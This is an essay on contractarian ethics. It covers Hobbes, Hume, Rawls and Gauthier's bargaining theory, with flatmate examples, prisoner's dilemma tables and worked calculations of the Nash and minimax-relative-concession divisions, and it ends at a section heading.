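# Morality as negotiation between agents with interests of their own

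## What it means to call morality a negotiation

Some moral philosophers hold that morality is largely a set of terms on which individuals with their own interests agree to live and work together. On this view, rules against theft, lying and violence are like the rules of a shared household, though the household is much larger and nobody remembers agreeing to them. Ana and Ben, for example, share a flat. Ana cooks most evenings and can't stand a dirty kitchen. Ben barely cooks, but he works nights and wants silence in the morning. After some weeks they settle on a cleaning rota and no music before noon, though neither gets quite what they wanted. When Ben skips his turn a month later, Ana thinks he owed her the cleaning. Ben makes excuses, which he probably wouldn't do if he saw the rota only as a prediction of his behaviour. Although they wanted different things, they now have a rule that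 both treat as binding.

Philosophers have long asked how far morality as a whole resembles that rota. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* (1996), the idea of a social contract goes back at least to Epicurus, took its modern form with Thomas Hobbes, and fell largely into disrepute after Kant until John Rawls revived it in the twentieth century.

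### Explanation, justification, psychology

Someone who calls morality a negotiation may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse. The explanatory claim is that people have moral rules because they needed to cooperate and the rules made cooperation work. The justificatory claim is that people should follow a moral rule because everyone who lives under it does better than they would without it. The psychological claim is that people judge whether an act is wrong by working out, perhaps without noticing, what everyone with a stake in it would agree to.

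Suppose Ana and Ben found the washing-up rota on the fridge when they moved in. No bargain between them explains it, but it may still serve them both, and that may be reason enough to keep it. If Ana instead bullied Ben into accepting the rota, a negotiation of sorts explains it but doesn't justify it. In either case, Ben may wash up on Tuesdays out of habit, without thinking about what anyone would agree to.

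Philosophers have defended some of these claims without the others. Carole Pateman, in *The Sexual Contract*, argues that men have kept up a largely unspoken agreement to dominate women, and Charles Mills, in *The Racial Contract*, argues that whites have kept up a similar agreement to dominate nonwhites. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* points out, both writers use the agreement to explain and condemn, and neither thinks it justifies anything. Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, uses an agreement only to justify principles. He asks which principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew their own class, talents or idea of a good life, a restriction he calls the veil of ignorance. He describes this choice as purely hypothetical, so it cannot explain where anybody's principles came from.

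Hume objected that the consent of one's ancestors does not bind oneself, and Ronald Dworkin later objected that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. The usual reply is that the imagined contract is a model of reasons and does not bind people as a signature does. If the imagined choosers have good reasons to accept a rule, and real people share those reasons, then real people have reason to accept the rule too. This reply seems sound, but it depends on real people sharing those reasons, so the imagined choice matters less to them as the choosers become less like them.

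The psychological claim differs in that only evidence about how people actually think could establish it. An early reason to doubt that it covers all of morality comes from Hume, who in *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice* contrasts justice with benevolence, which prompts people to act at once and without regard to any general scheme. His example is a parent who rushes to help a child and has no time to reflect on what other people are doing.

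### A compromise among the vulnerable

Plato's *The Republic* contains an account of justice as a bargain that is older than Epicurus. The character Glaucon presents it as the common opinion, not his own, hoping that Socrates will refute it. In this account, people learn from experience that suffering injustice does them more harm than committing it does them good. Those who cannot wrong others without being wronged themselves agree not to wrong one another, and this agreement gives rise to laws and covenants. Justice is a compromise between the best situation, wronging others and going unpunished, and the worst, being wronged with no power to retaliate, so people put up with it "not as a good, but as the lesser evil".

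Glaucon draws two awkward consequences from this. A man strong enough to resist would be mad to accept the agreement, and a man who could cheat unseen would have no reason to keep it. Glaucon illustrates the second with the story of Gyges, a shepherd who used a ring of invisibility to seduce a queen, kill a king and take the throne.

Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else. Nature has made people so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret scheming or by joining with others in the same danger. Because their abilities are similar, people have similar hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. They fight for gain, for safety and for reputation. Without a common power to keep them in awe, they live in what he calls a war of every man against every man, meaning a standing readiness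 to fight rather than constant battle. Nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on keeping the results, and nothing is unjust, because there is no law to break. Hobbes asked doubters to consider why they lock their chests at night. He did not believe that the whole world had ever lived in this condition, but he thought that civil wars came close.

Hobbes argues that fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life move people to seek peace, and that reason then suggests "articles of peace". Under the central article, each person gives up the right to take whatever he likes, provided that others do so too, and keeps only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. The condition is needed because anyone who gave up this right alone would make himself prey.

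### Why an agreement that helps everyone is hard to keep

Game theory can make this difficulty precise. Suppose, for illustration, that two flatmates can each clean or shirk this week. Cleaning takes 3 units of effort from whoever does it, and each turn of cleaning is worth 2 units to each flatmate. If both clean, each gets 4 units of benefit for 3 units of effort, a net gain of 1.

| | Ben cleans | Ben shirks |
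|---|---|---|
| Ana cleans | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana −1, Ben 2 |
| Ana shirks | Ana 2, Ben −1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben cleans, Ana gets 2 by shirking and 1 by cleaning. If Ben shirks, she gets 0 by shirking and −1 by cleaning. She gets more by shirking whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So both shirk and get nothing, although each would have got 1 if both had cleaned. Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma.

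A promise to clean does not change any number in the table. Hobbes held that contracts bind people through fear of what follows a breach, "for nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". In the table, a fine of 2 for shirking would make cleaning the better choice in both columns. Gyges's ring would let its wearer escape the fine. Jean Hampton argues against Hobbes that whatever stopped people from cooperating before the contract will still operate after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also applies this criticism to recent theories. David Gauthier, the leading modern defender of the Hobbesian approach, tried to show that rational people would nonetheless keep such agreements with others disposed to keep them.

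### When there is anything to agree about

People need terms only under certain conditions, which philosophers call the circumstances of justice. In *Of Justice*, Hume identifies these conditions by removing one feature of ordinary life at a time and asking whether justice would still be of any use. By justice he mainly means the rules of property and promising.

- If nature supplied everyone with more than they could want, nobody would bother to mark things off as "mine". People already treat air this way.
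- If supplies fell so low that most people would die whatever they did, the rules would lapse. Hume thinks it no crime for the survivors of a shipwreck to seize whatever will keep them alive.
- If everyone cared as much about every other person as about himself, each would be "a second self to another", and fences and contracts would be pointless. Close families come near to this.
- If we lived among rational creatures too weak ever to make us feel their resentment, humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice.
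- If each person could live and reproduce entirely alone, mutual restraint would serve no purpose.

Ordinary life lies between these extremes. People favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fairness, and nature provides little without work but a good deal with it. Hume's earlier treatment, *Of the origin of justice and property*, also emphasises how easily possessions change hands. Nobody can take another person's peace of mind, and someone who ruins another's health gains nothing from it. Only external goods can pass intact from one owner to the next, and there are never enough of them.

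Rawls adopts this account, says he adds nothing essential to it, and sorts the conditions into objective and subjective circumstances. The objective circumstances are that many people share a territory, their powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest, everyone is vulnerable to attack and to having their plans blocked by the others acting together, and resources are moderately scarce. The subjective circumstances are that people's needs make cooperation worthwhile, but their different plans of life lead them to make conflicting claims, and their limited knowledge and judgement leave them with different religious and political beliefs. Without these conditions, he says, there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage without threats to life or limb.

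The condition about power is uncomfortable because it makes justice depend on the other party's ability to resist. Hume applied it to animals without much hesitation. He also remarked that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards American Indians, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. Anyone who defends the condition needs to explain how those who cannot resist should be treated.

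### How the terms depend on the fallback

Even in the right conditions, people who would all gain from some agreement still have to decide which one to make. Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 units of benefit to divide, and each values every unit equally. The disagreement point is what each gets if talks fail, and the cooperative surplus is what they can gain together beyond it. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers will choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. This division is now called the Nash bargaining solution.

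If both fallbacks are 0 and Ana's share is *x*, the product is *x*(10 − *x*). It is largest when *x* is 5, since 5 × 5 is 25 and 6 × 4 is only 24. If Ana has a sister with a spare room, so that her fallback is worth 4 while Ben's stays at 0, the surplus shrinks to 6 and the product becomes (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*). An even split now gives 1 × 5, or 5, while the product peaks at 9, when Ana takes 7 and Ben takes 3. Each party gets its own fallback plus half of the surplus, so each extra unit of fallback adds half a unit to that party's share.

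Ana did nothing to deserve the larger share. She gets it because she has a sister with a spare room. More troublingly, she would gain just as much from being able to harm Ben. Suppose she has no spare room to go to, but can leave Ben 4 units below zero if he refuses her terms. The fallbacks are then 0 and −4, the surplus is 14, and Ana again ends up with 7 and Ben with 3.

Rawls made this complaint about a related method, which R. B. Braithwaite had applied to two musicians, Matthew and Luke, who can hear each other through the wall. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both played at once than neither played, while Luke, a pianist, would rather have silence. Because Luke would suffer more if they failed to agree, Braithwaite's calculation gives Matthew twenty-six evenings of play to Luke's seventeen. Rawls then supposes that Matthew is a drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and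 that Luke is a violinist. The method now lets Matthew play whenever he likes. "Clearly something has gone wrong", Rawls comments. He argues that the calculation takes the starting point as given, when the starting point is what needs a moral defence. He says that giving to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice at all, and he cites a similar criticism of Nash's solution by Amartya Sen.

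### Contractarianism and contractualism

Those who tie morality to agreement disagree about what to do with that complaint. Contractarianism, which descends from Hobbes, holds that moral rules are the ones agents would accept for their own advantage. Contractualism, which descends from Kant, holds that moral rules are the ones that can be justified to each person as an equal. Gauthier is the standard example of a contractarian. Rawls and T. M. Scanlon count as contractualists, and Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject.

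The seven-to-three division shows how contractarians and contractualists differ. A contractarian takes Ana's access to her sister's spare room into account, because terms that ignored it would give her less than she could expect from a bargain, and she might well not keep them. A contractualist asks why Ben, as Ana's equal, should accept the spare room as a reason for getting less. The parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance still look after their own interests, but they cannot exploit advantages like the spare room because they do not know they have them.

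Contractarians have the larger ambition of deriving moral reasons from non-moral ones, and so answering someone who asks why they should be moral at all. But if no moral limits apply before the bargaining starts, threats may shape the result, and if the theorist puts limits in beforehand, it becomes unclear how much of the resulting morality comes from the agreement. Some contractarians try to show that rationality or strategy alone supplies the limits, but whether they succeed is still disputed. Contractualists avoid this difficulty by assuming from the outset that persons are equals, which leaves them with less to offer a sceptic who doubts that.

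The disagreement also has a practical side. Rules designed for purely self-interested people should hold up even if many people turn out to be like that. But real people often trust each other, and they may find such rules wasteful and rather silly.

### Selfishness and interests of one's own

The bargaining picture does not require people to be selfish. Hume thought that almost everyone's kind affections, taken together, outweigh their selfish ones, and he pointed out that most heads of families spend the larger part of their fortunes on their wives and children. He added that such generosity can divide people almost as effectively as selfishness does, since each person favours his own relations and acquaintances. Two parents can compete for the last place at a school, for example, without wanting anything for themselves.

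The preferences that matter here are what Gauthier calls non-tuistic, meaning that they take no account of the other parties' interests. Each parent at the school gate may have non-tuistic preferences towards the other while being devoted to a child. Rawls similarly distinguishes interests in the self, such as wealth and prestige, from the interests *of* a self, which are whatever aims a person has. His parties take no interest in one another's interests, but their aims may be spiritual or self-sacrificing.

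An agent's own interests, as the term is used here, are what it wants or needs for itself, as distinct from what it wants for others. The term is narrower than Rawls's "interests of a self" and wider than selfishness. Ben's morning sleep is an interest of his own, for example, but wanting it is not selfish.

Almost all human beings have interests of their own, and so do most of the idealised characters in this literature. Hume's "second selves" still count their own good equally with everyone else's, and he observes that one of them would turn down a favour that hurt the giver more than it helped the recipient. Rawls imagines an association of saints who never dispute about justice because they agree on a single religious end, but he warns that saints with different ideals can be as irreconcilably opposed as anybody. Both also describe whole communities of such people. A single agent that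 wants nothing for itself, living among ordinary people who want a great deal, is a stranger case. It might be indifferent to every outcome, or it might care only about others. Either way, it has no share to request for itself and no loss of its own to fear if negotiations fail. If moral rules are terms that parties accept for the sake of their own interests, it is unclear what reason such an agent would have to accept them, or whether the others could ever count it as a party.

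## Morality as a rational bargain

If people accept moral rules for the sake of their own interests, it should be possible to derive the rules from those interests alone. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, made the most thorough attempt to do this. Margaret Moore quotes his claim that morality can be generated "from the non-moral premises of rational choice". He could not use any moral assumptions, because he thought that morality faced a "foundational crisis". Moral demands seem to bind people whatever they want, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier asked why anyone should heed them rather than dismiss them as a leftover from worn-out beliefs. An answer that appealed to duty or fairness would persuade only those who already cared about them.

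So his theory has to use rationality to explain who the bargainers are, where they start, what they would agree on and why they would keep to the agreement.

### How doing one's best goes wrong

Gauthier once thought that this could not be done. In the mid-1960s he gave a paper on the conflict between self-interest and morality, and the philosopher Howard Sobel sketched a table to show him that he was talking about the prisoner's dilemma. In 1967 Gauthier wrote that anyone who needs a non-moral reason for being moral cannot have one. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, a lecture he gave while finishing the book, Gauthier (1983) says flatly that this claim was wrong.

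An egoist, in the lecture's sense, is anyone who tries to get as much as he can of whatever he values, where his values have no necessary connection with anybody else's. He need not be selfish. Such a person does well as long as the world around him stays fixed while he chooses. Suppose Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza. Jane only has to estimate the chance of a pizza delivery. Gauthier calls this parametric choice. But if Brian wants to go only if Jane goes, then Jane's choice depends on what she expects Brian to do, and his choice depends on what he expects her to do. This is strategic choice, and it causes problems for egoism.

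Gauthier uses the same distinction against Rawls. Behind the veil of ignorance, people can't tell themselves apart, so they have nothing to bargain with, and a problem about many people becomes one about a single representative choosing for everyone under uncertainty. Gauthier's bargainers know their own abilities and aims, and each has to be satisfied from his own point of view.

In a perfectly competitive market, egoists would face fixed prices and reach a Pareto-optimal result, meaning that no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off. Gauthier therefore calls the ideal market a "morally free zone", where people need no moral restraint. But in most of life, self-interest does not lead to such results. Gauthier adapts an example from the political scientist Russell Hardin, in which ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and each unit is worth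 $1 to every one of the ten. If they all pay, each gets $10 of benefit for $5. But whoever pays recovers only $1 of his $5, so he is $4 better off not paying, whatever the others do. All ten reason this way, so nobody pays for the good.

The ten have failed as a group, but as Gauthier himself insists, this does not show that egoism defeats itself. None of them could have done better for himself by choosing differently, and each can correctly say that he was the victim of the other nine. To persuade an egoist, one has to show that his own way of choosing makes *him* worse off. Gauthier thinks he can show this, and also that people who see it will want terms on which to cooperate. In the book he works out the terms before he explains why people would keep them.

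### Who bargains, and from where

Gauthier assumes that the parties have non-tuistic preferences, meaning that none of them cares whether the others do well or badly. He accepts that people care about those close to them, but argues that affection reaches only a few people, while moral rules have to govern dealings with everyone else. This assumption also protects generous people from having their generosity exploited.

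The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, reports an objection by Donald Hubin that real people do care about those they deal with, and so may be unwilling to keep a bargain designed for people who don't. This seems to me the more damaging objection, because the theory depends so much on people keeping their bargains. Gauthier, like Rawls, also treats envy and spite as irrational because they make cooperation for mutual advantage impossible. But many people are envious or spiteful, so the theory then covers fewer of the people whom moral rules have to govern.

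The parties also need a starting point for bargaining. In the earlier flatmates case, Ana could raise her share from 5 to 7 units by threatening to leave Ben 4 units below zero. Gauthier rules this out with what he calls the Lockean proviso, after John Locke, under which nobody may better his own position through dealings that worsen someone else's. Whatever a party has gained by force or fraud, or by pushing his costs on to others, does not count as his when the bargaining begins. Ana's threat therefore doesn't count, and the split goes back to 5 and 5. She can still count her sister's spare room, since having it doesn't make Ben worse off, and if they are only negotiating a rota it still gets her 7.

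When people bargain over moral principles themselves, Gauthier excludes more of their advantages. They must bargain as if no society yet existed, using only their natural assets. They could use physical strength or a quick mind, but not a spare room.

The proviso sounds like a moral rule, so Gauthier has to explain why egoists would accept it. He answers that people won't willingly keep terms that reflect earlier coercion. Suppose Ben agrees to take 3 units because Ana is threatening him, and in return Ana gives up the means to carry out the threat. Ben now has no reason to be satisfied with 3, because he accepted it only to avoid a danger that has passed. If Ana is rational, she can foresee this, so she should look for terms that Ben would still accept once the threat is gone.

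This argument works if Ana has to give up her threat to get the agreement. If she can easily keep up the threat, Ben will go on taking 3 out of fear, and she doesn't need him to find the terms acceptable. So the argument supports the proviso best where coercion is hard to sustain and willing cooperation is valuable, which is true of only some societies and relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there is only a fine line between giving in to threatened violence and accepting a poor deal to escape destitution. The proviso forbids Ana to make Ben poor, but if he is already poor through nobody's doing, it lets her benefit from his desperation.

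### Dividing the gains

From this starting point, each party first claims the most that cooperation could give her without leaving anyone worse off than no agreement would. These claims nearly always add up to more than there is, so somebody has to concede. Gauthier measures a concession as a proportion of what the party stood to gain:

relative concession = (maximum claim − share received) ÷ (maximum claim − starting point)

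His rule, minimax relative concession, selects the agreement in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

Gauthier needs a proportion because each person's benefits are measured on a separate scale. He compares such a scale to temperature, where the zero and the size of a degree are arbitrary. Nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether a unit of benefit to Ana is as large as a unit to Ben. But if Ana gives up a quarter of what she could have gained, that fraction is the same whatever units she uses.

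People are supposed to accept the rule purely because it is rational. Everyone wants the best terms available and knows that everyone else does too, so Gauthier argues that nobody can expect another rational person to accept terms she would refuse herself. If Ana would refuse to give up half of her claim, she can't expect Ben to give up half of his. Bluffing is useless because the parties know each other's preferences, and threats are useless because carrying them out would hurt the person who made them.

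Suppose Ana and Ben's landlord will pay for 10 hours of cleaning a week if they can agree on how to divide them. Ana could use all 10 hours, but Ben could use only 6. Each hour a person can use is worth one unit to them, and without agreement they both get nothing. If Ana gets *x* units and Ben gets *y*, then *x* + *y* is at most 10 and *y* is at most 6.

The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the gains, still gives them 5 hours each, since Ben's limit of 6 doesn't get in the way. Under minimax relative concession the limit matters a great deal. Ana claims 10 and Ben claims 6, and their concessions are equal when

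(10 − *x*) ÷ 10 = (6 − *y*) ÷ 6, which simplifies to *x* ÷ 10 = *y* ÷ 6.

Since *x* + *y* = 10, Ana gets 6.25 hours and Ben gets 3.75, and each gives up 37.5% of their own maximum claim. If each got 5 hours, Ana would give up 50% and Ben about 17%.

Ben has a good complaint against Gauthier's division. If he could have used all 10 hours, both methods would have given him 5. His limit rules out only divisions that give him more than 6 hours, and neither method would have given him that many anyway. Yet Gauthier's rule gives him an hour and a quarter less because of this limit.

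Ana's complaint against the Nash solution is easier to see if Ben can use at most 4 hours. The Nash solution then gives him all 4 and leaves Ana with 6, which is 40% less than she claimed. She might reasonably object that Ben has given up nothing. Gauthier's rule would give her about 7.1 hours and Ben about 2.9, so each would give up roughly 29%.

I think 5 and 5 is the fairer answer to the original problem, mainly because two people with equal standing are dividing hours, and Ben's limit is no good reason to depart from equality. If he could benefit from only 6 hours because he was ill, the case for equality would be even stronger, since Gauthier's rule would give him a smaller share because of his illness. But this argument depends on comparing Ana's hours with Ben's, and Gauthier's bargainers have no common unit for comparing their benefits and no prior commitment to equality. They can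 compare what fraction of their own claim each has given up, and by that measure 6.25 and 3.75 is the even-handed result.

So the choice between the two methods depends on whether options that nobody will ever choose should affect the outcome, as they do under Gauthier's rule but not under the Nash solution. It is hard to see how rationality alone could settle this, and unless it does, rational bargainers don't yet have a determinate set of moral rules.

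### Whether equal rationality means equal treatment

Both methods assume symmetry, which means that they treat the bargainers alike if their situations are exactly alike. This assumption is more questionable than it looks.

In the earlier example, Ana and Ben divide 10 units that either could use in full, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Instead of maximising the plain product *x*(10 − *x*), one could raise Ana's gain to the power 0.7 and Ben's to the power 0.3, then maximise the product of those. Ana then gets 7 and Ben gets 3. This formula still wastes nothing, leaves both better off than no agreement, and gives the same division whatever units the parties use to measure their gains. It lacks only symmetry. The exponents might represent Ana's greater stubbornness or her greater willingness to wait.

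Gauthier rules out such differences by having an ideally rational self represent each person, so that nobody gains from being the better haggler. But two perfectly rational people with equal bargaining skill can still differ in how long they are prepared to hold out. If they do, the more patient one has no obvious reason to settle for half.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Thrasher argued in 2014 that assumptions like symmetry are substantive constraints that contractarians are not entitled to, and Johanna Thoma defended their place in contractarian theory in 2015. One argument for them is that the theory is meant to identify the terms people have reason to accept, given what each could gain from cooperating, rather than to predict an actual negotiation. For that purpose, it may be proper to ignore who can hold out longest.

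That seems right about what Gauthier is trying to do, but he still has to explain why patience should be ignored when natural talent counts. He can't say that rewarding patience would be unfair, because that is a moral answer. He could say instead that people are more likely to keep symmetrical terms, which would fit the rest of his theory. But then symmetry would depend on evidence about which terms people keep, and would no longer follow from the idea of rationality. On the whole, I think Thrasher has the stronger argument, at least against a theory that is supposed to use no moral premises.

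### Why anyone would keep the bargain

Even if egoists could agree on terms, each would still have to decide whether to honour them. Hobbes raised this difficulty through a character he called the Foole, who admits that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but asks why he should keep one when he would do better by breaking it. Hobbes replied that nobody can survive without allies, and that a known covenant-breaker could find allies only through their mistake, which he cannot reasonably count on. This reply has some force in a small band surrounded by enemies, but in a large city, where people often deal with strangers, a careful cheat might reasonably count on such mistakes.

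According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean Hampton objects to Hobbes that the contract does not remove what made people fight before it, whether that was passions such as greed and fear or the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma.

Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign who punishes breaches. Gauthier wanted a solution that didn't rely on punishment, and he found it by asking which *disposition* would benefit a person most, rather than which *act*. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever will get him the most. A constrained maximiser passes up extra gain to cooperate on fair terms, provided she expects the other party to do the same. If she expects the other party to cheat, she protects herself just as a straightforward maximiser would.

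A straightforward maximiser does better than a constrained maximiser when the other person is going to cooperate. But Gauthier argues that a straightforward maximiser won't often meet such partners. If people can tell what sort of person he is, constrained maximisers will cooperate with each other and refuse to cooperate with him. His disposition therefore leaves him with worse opportunities than theirs, even though he makes the most of the ones he has.

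This doesn't depend on building a reputation. Gauthier imagines people who know they will face such a situation only once in their lives. If they can read one another's dispositions, each would still do better to be a constrained maximiser, since she would cooperate with other constrained maximisers and lose nothing to the rest.

### When constraint pays

Gauthier assumes in the book that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. In Koons's (1994) statement of the central argument, a person is more likely to be taken for a constrained maximiser if she is one, and people taken for constrained maximisers get more chances to benefit from cooperation.

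How much better than guessing do people have to be? Take payoffs of 1 for exploiting someone, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Suppose that people meet at random, and let:

- *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population,
- *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate,
- *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will mistake him for one of her own kind, while he sees what she is and exploits her.

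In all other meetings both parties defect and get 1/3.

A constrained maximiser therefore starts with 1/3. She gains another 1/3 whenever she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, which happens with probability *rp*. She loses 1/3 whenever she meets a straightforward maximiser who takes her in, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. So she can expect

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

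A straightforward maximiser also starts with 1/3. He gains another 2/3 whenever he meets a constrained maximiser and exploits her, which happens with probability *rq*. So he can expect

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

Subtracting 1/3 from both and multiplying by 3, she does better than he does when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Moving the *q* terms to one side gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*.

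If half the population is constrained, *r* is 1/2 and the right-hand side is 3, so the chance of two constrained maximisers recognising each other must be more than three times the chance of one being exploited. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, the constrained maximiser expects 0.433 and the straightforward one 0.400. If exploiters get slightly better at hiding and *q* rises to 0.3, the figures become 0.417 and 0.433, and the straightforward maximiser does better.

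| Constrained share of the population | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

With these payoffs the requirement never falls below 2, even when nearly everyone is constrained, because successful exploitation gains twice as much over the baseline as cooperation does. The requirement grows without limit as constrained maximisers become rarer, because they have fewer people to cooperate with and more who might exploit them. So the argument gives a reason to be constrained to people who already live among a good number of constrained maximisers and are fairly good judges of character. It gives no such reason to the first constrained maximiser in a population of egoists, and it can't explain how a population comes to have many of them.

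Gauthier accepts that the actual benefits depend on these facts. He expects cooperators to get better at spotting egoists and at showing their own disposition, because so much is at stake for them. I'm less sure that this helps, since egoists have just as much reason to get better at disguise. A German-language critique, *David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung*, counts the assumption of translucency among the theory's weaknesses and calls it overly optimistic.

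### Pretending, and meaning it

The Foole can reply that he only needs other people to think he is a constrained maximiser, so he may as well pretend to be one and cheat when it is safe.

Gauthier admits that pretending to be trustworthy will sometimes be the rational policy, but he denies that it always will be. Other people may be too hard to deceive, or the act too much of a strain to keep up, and then the easiest way to get the benefits of being trusted is to be trustworthy. He suggests that the kind of honesty that is the best policy may be one that people can't give up once they adopt it.

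In the terms of the derivation, someone who pretends well is a straightforward maximiser with a high *q*. The reply therefore works only against clumsy pretenders. If a few people lie easily, Gauthier has given them no reason to be moral, though he may have given everybody else one. That would still be a substantial result, but he set out to show that anyone who reasons correctly will accept moral constraint, and a gifted liar who rejects it doesn't seem to have reasoned badly.

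Sincere constrained maximisers also face a problem. Suppose Ana has become one, and Ben, who could tell, has already done his share of the cleaning and is moving out tomorrow. She can get 1 by shirking or 2/3 by doing her share, and nothing else will ever depend on her choice. It was rational for her to become someone who would clean, but it may not be rational for her to actually clean.

Gauthier says that it is. In MacIntosh's outline of the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, acquiring the disposition is rational because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain, and acting on it is rational once one has it. But the second step doesn't follow automatically from the first. Derek Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that a robber's threats will have no effect on him. Taking the drug is very sensible, but what he does under its influence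 is still crazy. Someone who thinks that rational acts are the ones that bring the most utility could likewise say that Ana was wise to acquire the disposition, even though it now makes her act unwisely.

Gauthier answers that people can choose their standard of rationality as well as their habits. A person who sees that another standard would leave her better off has reason to adopt it, and afterwards she judges her acts by it. He says that adopting conditional cooperation is the egoist's last act as an egoist. This would also let him escape Hampton's dilemma, because people would no longer reason in the way that had led them to break agreements.

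This answer is attractive, but it comes close to assuming the morality it was meant to derive. Under the new standard, it is rational for Ana to keep fair agreements with people who keep theirs, even when she would gain by cheating, which is very nearly how a moral person behaves. One may suspect that Gauthier has built morality into rationality and then derived morality from the result. In his defence, he doesn't simply assume the new standard, since the egoist is supposed to choose it on egoistic grounds. So the charge doesn't succeed outright, but it shows how much the argument depends on its weakest step, the inference that an act is rational because it comes from a disposition that is advantageous to have.

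### The theory after 2013

Gauthier eventually gave up that step. In "Twenty-Five On", a 2013 essay looking back at his book, he stopped describing moral people as maximisers who hold themselves back. According to a review of his collected papers, *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues in later essays that the orthodox maximising theory of rational choice is mistaken and that a theory based on Pareto-optimality and cooperation should replace it. On the orthodox theory, institutions can respond to a prisoner's dilemma only by changing the payoffs or the way people act on their preferences, whereas on the new theory rational people would not forgo the gains from cooperation.

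Gauthier also dropped the idea that moral principles come out of a bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replaced it with a principle he calls maximin proportionate gain, which says that the right outcome is the one in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. A party's proportionate gain is the gain he actually makes divided by his potential gain. His potential gain is the difference between what he gets if he receives all the benefits of cooperation (the cooperative maximum) and what he gets if he receives none of them (the cooperative minimum).

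For Ana and Ben's cleaning hours, the minimum is 0 for both, and the maximum is 10 for her and 6 for him. A division of 5 and 5 gives them proportionate gains of 50% and 83%, the smaller being 50%. A division of 6.25 and 3.75 gives them 62.5% each, and no other division makes the smaller gain larger than that. Minimax relative concession gave the same division, because someone who concedes 37.5% of his possible gain receives the other 62.5%. Moehler (2016), in *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism*, therefore treats the two as one principle under a new name.

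Ben can therefore still complain about losing an hour and a quarter, but the revision changes the argument for the division. The argument no longer needs an explanation of why equally rational bargainers would make equal concessions, or why it is rational to act on a disposition that no longer benefits the agent. Ana should do her share of the cleaning because that is her part in the best outcome she and Ben can reach together, and acting rationally now means doing one's part in such an outcome.

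But the Foole never agreed to that. In 1983 Gauthier had distinguished his approach from two older answers to the egoist. Plato and others had said that the egoist was wrong about what is good, and Kant had said that he was wrong about what reason requires. Gauthier claimed that he could accept everything the egoist believed about value and reason and still show him that he ought to change. On the later theory, the egoist is wrong about reason, much as Kant had said. Moehler agrees with Gauthier that orthodox rational choice cannot justify the principle. If they are right, an egoist who sticks to maximising can hear the whole revised argument and keep breaking his covenants without contradicting himself.

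## Morality as unspoken compromise between unequal parties

Nobody ever made the bargain that Gauthier described, so the Foole can always object that he never agreed to it. An older approach looks for a tacit agreement that people have actually made.

Hume thought that respect for property rests on such an agreement. Each person sees that he gains by leaving his neighbour's goods alone, provided that the neighbour does the same. Once each has shown the other that he sees this, both begin to act on it. Two men who pull the oars of a boat do so by agreement in this sense, although they have made no promises to each other. The rule about property grows slowly, as people repeatedly find that breaking it harms them, and the same experience makes them more confident about how others will behave. Hume thought that languages and money arose in the same way.

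Hume left promises out because he thought promising makes no sense until a convention exists to support it. A promise is an act of will that creates an obligation, but in Hume's theory obligations depend on people's sentiments, and nobody can change a sentiment just by willing it. So anyone who bases morality on a promise needs an earlier rule that promises bind. Hume's rowers can cooperate without such a rule, because they need only see that the boat won't get anywhere unless they both row.

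In *Justice and Moral Bargaining* (1983), the Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman adds that the rowers would like to row at different speeds. Each keeps adjusting to the other until they pull together, normally at a rate somewhere between the two. Harman holds that all of morality consists of conventions that people reach through this kind of continual tacit bargaining. Because the bargainers have different powers and resources, the terms are a compromise, which keeps changing. Sometimes the bargaining is more open, as when a seller arrives at prices that customers will accept or when employers and workers reach an understanding about wages.

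In *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, the Spanish translation of his 1975 article "Moral Relativism Defended", Harman (2015) defines the agreement more precisely: each member of a group intends to keep to some plan or set of principles, on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. In *Rationality in Agreement*, Harman (1988) contrasts this with Rawls's hypothetical agreement and with Gauthier's theory, in which certain principles of impartiality come before any actual agreement. For Harman, the principles that apply to a person come from conventions she has actually accepted in dealing with other people. This answers Dworkin's complaint about hypothetical agreements, but it also means that the terms are whatever people have settled on, however unfair the process was.

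### Why harming seems worse than not helping

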